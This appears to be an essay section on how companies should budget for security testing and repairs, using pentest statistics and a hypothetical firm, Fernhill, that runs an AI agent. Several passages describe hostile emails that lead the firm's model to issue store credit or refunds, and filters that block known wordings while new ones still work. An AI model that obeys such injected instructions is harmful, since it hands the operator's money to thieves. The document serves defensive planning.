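*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of real companies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities. Both authors have ties to Coalition, a cyber insurer, so the review isn't fully independent, but it draws on far more than one company's clients. Reducing what attackers can reach from outside ranked first and fast patching second.

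The review's best example of a misleading correlation also involves multi-factor authentication. Among companies hit by ransomware, 69% of those that used it paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those that didn't. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help a company restore its files, so the likely explanation is that well-run companies have both secure logins and good backups. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* concludes that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one. This favours spending on checking and maintaining existing controls over buying another product.

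The review cites a finding from Coalition, an insurer that works with the review team, that clients who left a critical vulnerability unrepaired were 33% more likely to file a claim. This is a correlation, but there is a plain mechanism for it, since attackers can exploit a vulnerability until it is repaired.

In a book on cyber insurance based on interviews, observations and documents, Talesh argues that insurers' risk-management services reassure clients and the public but do little to improve security. Fernhill could reasonably use insurers' data to shorten its list of options but ignore the advice that comes with the policy.

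### Which findings companies repair

The largest published set of figures on repairs comes from Cobalt, the testing vendor, which benefits when reports show that flaws go unrepaired. The research firm Cyentia Institute analysed the data, and its *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 Cobalt tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) adds details on AI, and its *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the figures from a year earlier.

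| | AI and language-model applications | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that testers rated high-risk | 32% | 12% across all tests |
| High-risk findings that companies fixed, 2026 report | 38% | 77% for APIs, the interfaces between programs |
| High-risk findings that companies fixed, 2025 report | 21% | 69% across all tests |
| Median time to fix a high-risk finding | 36 days, up from 19 | 39 days at the median organisation |

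When companies fix an AI finding, they take about as long as they do for other findings, but they leave most AI findings open, unlike the others. Cobalt attributes the rise in the time to fix AI findings, from 19 to 36 days, to companies starting on harder problems after previously fixing only the easy ones. That is plausible, since the share they fixed also rose, though Cobalt would also have had an explanation if the time had fallen.

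AI repairs could look worse than they are, partly because AI products are newer and their owners have had less time to fix them. A finding can also stay open after most of the risk is gone. If Fernhill caps store credit but the model still follows instructions in hostile emails, a tester may correctly keep the finding about the model open even though thieves can no longer get much.

Cobalt's chief technology officer says in *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* that many of the flaws lie inside the model, where a customer's security team often can't fix them. He recommends blocking the model's access to data instead. A company that rents its model should therefore budget for limits on the data it can reach.

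Testing budgets have grown faster than repairs. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) reports that eight in ten organisations increased their budgets for offensive security, which mainly means testing. Companies fixed 48% of all findings according to the 2025 report and 52% according to the 2026 one. A company with many unfixed findings will usually gain more from hiring an engineer to fix them than from ordering another test.

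The people who set the budget may not know about the list of unfixed findings. In Cobalt's survey, 57% of top executives said that their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the staff who did the work agreed. At Fernhill, each day's delay on the $120,000 fix costs about $770 in avoidable losses. A monthly note that multiplied the age of the oldest serious finding by its daily cost would show the chief executive clearly how much the delay had cost.

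### Money follows what is easy to test

An agent can send thousands of hostile emails overnight, but testing a theft of weights takes months of preparation. The emails therefore produce more findings, and if managers budget by counting findings, defenses against such emails get more money. In Cobalt's AI tests, prompt injection made up 37.6% of findings, while insecure plugins and model theft together made up 0.5%. Testers rated half of the findings in those two categories high-risk, compared with about a third of the prompt injections. A budget that followed the counts would give prompt injection 75 times as much as the other two combined. Most of Cobalt's clients probably have no valuable weights to steal, so the counts may be a good guide to spending for them, but they would be a very bad one for Fernhill.

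The best remedy is to list what the company could lose, and how much, before ordering any tests. *Investing in Cybersecurity* also starts by valuing each set of information. Fernhill can also enter "nobody has tested this" in the risk register as a separate risk, with an owner and a date. A manager who sees that nobody has tested for the largest loss on the list will find it harder to spend the whole budget on email security.

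### Teams repair the finding and leave the cause

Suppose the consultants send Fernhill twelve hostile emails that work, and the engineers add a filter for each. All twelve findings are closed and the report looks excellent, but a thirteenth wording still works. The engineers fix only the emails they were shown because a ticket usually covers a single attack and they have other work to do.

Fernhill could require that every serious finding include its cause, and that someone look for the same cause elsewhere before closing the finding. It also helps to count causes instead of findings, because twelve closed tickets with the same cause may reflect only one repair.

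Fixing the cause of a flaw is usually cheaper early on, before other software depends on the mistake. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) models secure engineering before a product's release as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty and raise the attacker's costs. In the model, this work increases the return on security spending and lowers costs after release. The result comes from a calculation, not a study of real projects, but it fits common experience. It is a good reason to have outsiders review a design early, as Anthropic's auditors did before the company's protections for model weights were complete.

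The narrow repair can also be worth making. If thieves are using one email wording, Fernhill should block it immediately, then keep the ticket open while it looks for the cause.

### Tests that a company orders to pass

Some clients want a clean report for a customer or a regulator, and they can get one by choosing an easy scope. Cobalt found that 40% of organisations test mainly for compliance, while 53% run testing as a continuous programme. Those with continuous programmes were 4.5 times as likely to fix critical findings within three days as those that tested for compliance or only occasionally. Differences in funding probably explain part of that gap.

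Schneier argues in *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?* that there are only two good reasons to order a test. Either the company will fix what the testers find, or somebody needs a frightening report to persuade the boss to spend more. If neither applies, he says the company can skip the test and assume it is vulnerable. He also warns that a report full of unrepaired flaws could turn up in a lawsuit after a breach, so a company with no money for repairs has a reason not to test.

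The value-of-a-test example also supports setting aside repair money before the testers start. The whole $28,800 comes from cases in which Fernhill finds the flaw and buys the fix, so the test is worth nothing if there is no money for the fix. Fernhill has an 18% chance of needing $120,000 for this flaw, an expected cost of $21,600, and a shared reserve for several tests would be easier to justify than a separate one for each.

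Someone outside the department being tested should also choose the test's scope. Fernhill could judge the support manager on how quickly the department repairs serious findings rather than on clean reports, but it would have to stop the manager from arguing that every serious finding is minor.

### Controls to fund without a finding

A company that waits for findings will underfund anything a test can't easily reach. For some controls, it shouldn't wait.

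The decision is simplest when a control is cheap and the problem is likely. Fernhill should buy a fix without testing for the flaw first whenever the chance that the flaw exists is greater than the cost of the fix divided by the loss it would avoid. For the $120,000 fix, that threshold is about 43%. A daily refund limit that costs $5,000 and would avoid a $100,000 loss has a threshold of 5%, and debating whether the chance is above 5% could cost more than the limit.

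Logs are another case, because a company without them can't recognise an attack or learn much from a simulated one. If Fernhill deletes the agent's prompts after 48 hours, it can't use a test to find out how many attacks it has already missed.

The case for spending in advance is strongest for losses that Fernhill can't reverse. It can wait for the first few refund thefts, learn which defence is weakest and repair it, which may well be cheaper than defending everything in advance. But it can't undo a theft of model weights, so it should budget for two-person approval and limits on outgoing traffic before anyone proves that they are missing.

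Critics of buying controls because "we need it anyway" can object that every vendor makes the same argument, and that a company can spend its whole budget on sensible precautions that overlap. Fernhill could keep the list short by requiring whoever proposes a control to name the loss it prevents and the nightly check that will show it is still on. The check belongs in the same budget line as the control, because paying for a control doesn't ensure that it runs. Anthropic had already paid for the classifiers that didn't run on its contractors' platforms for eleven months.
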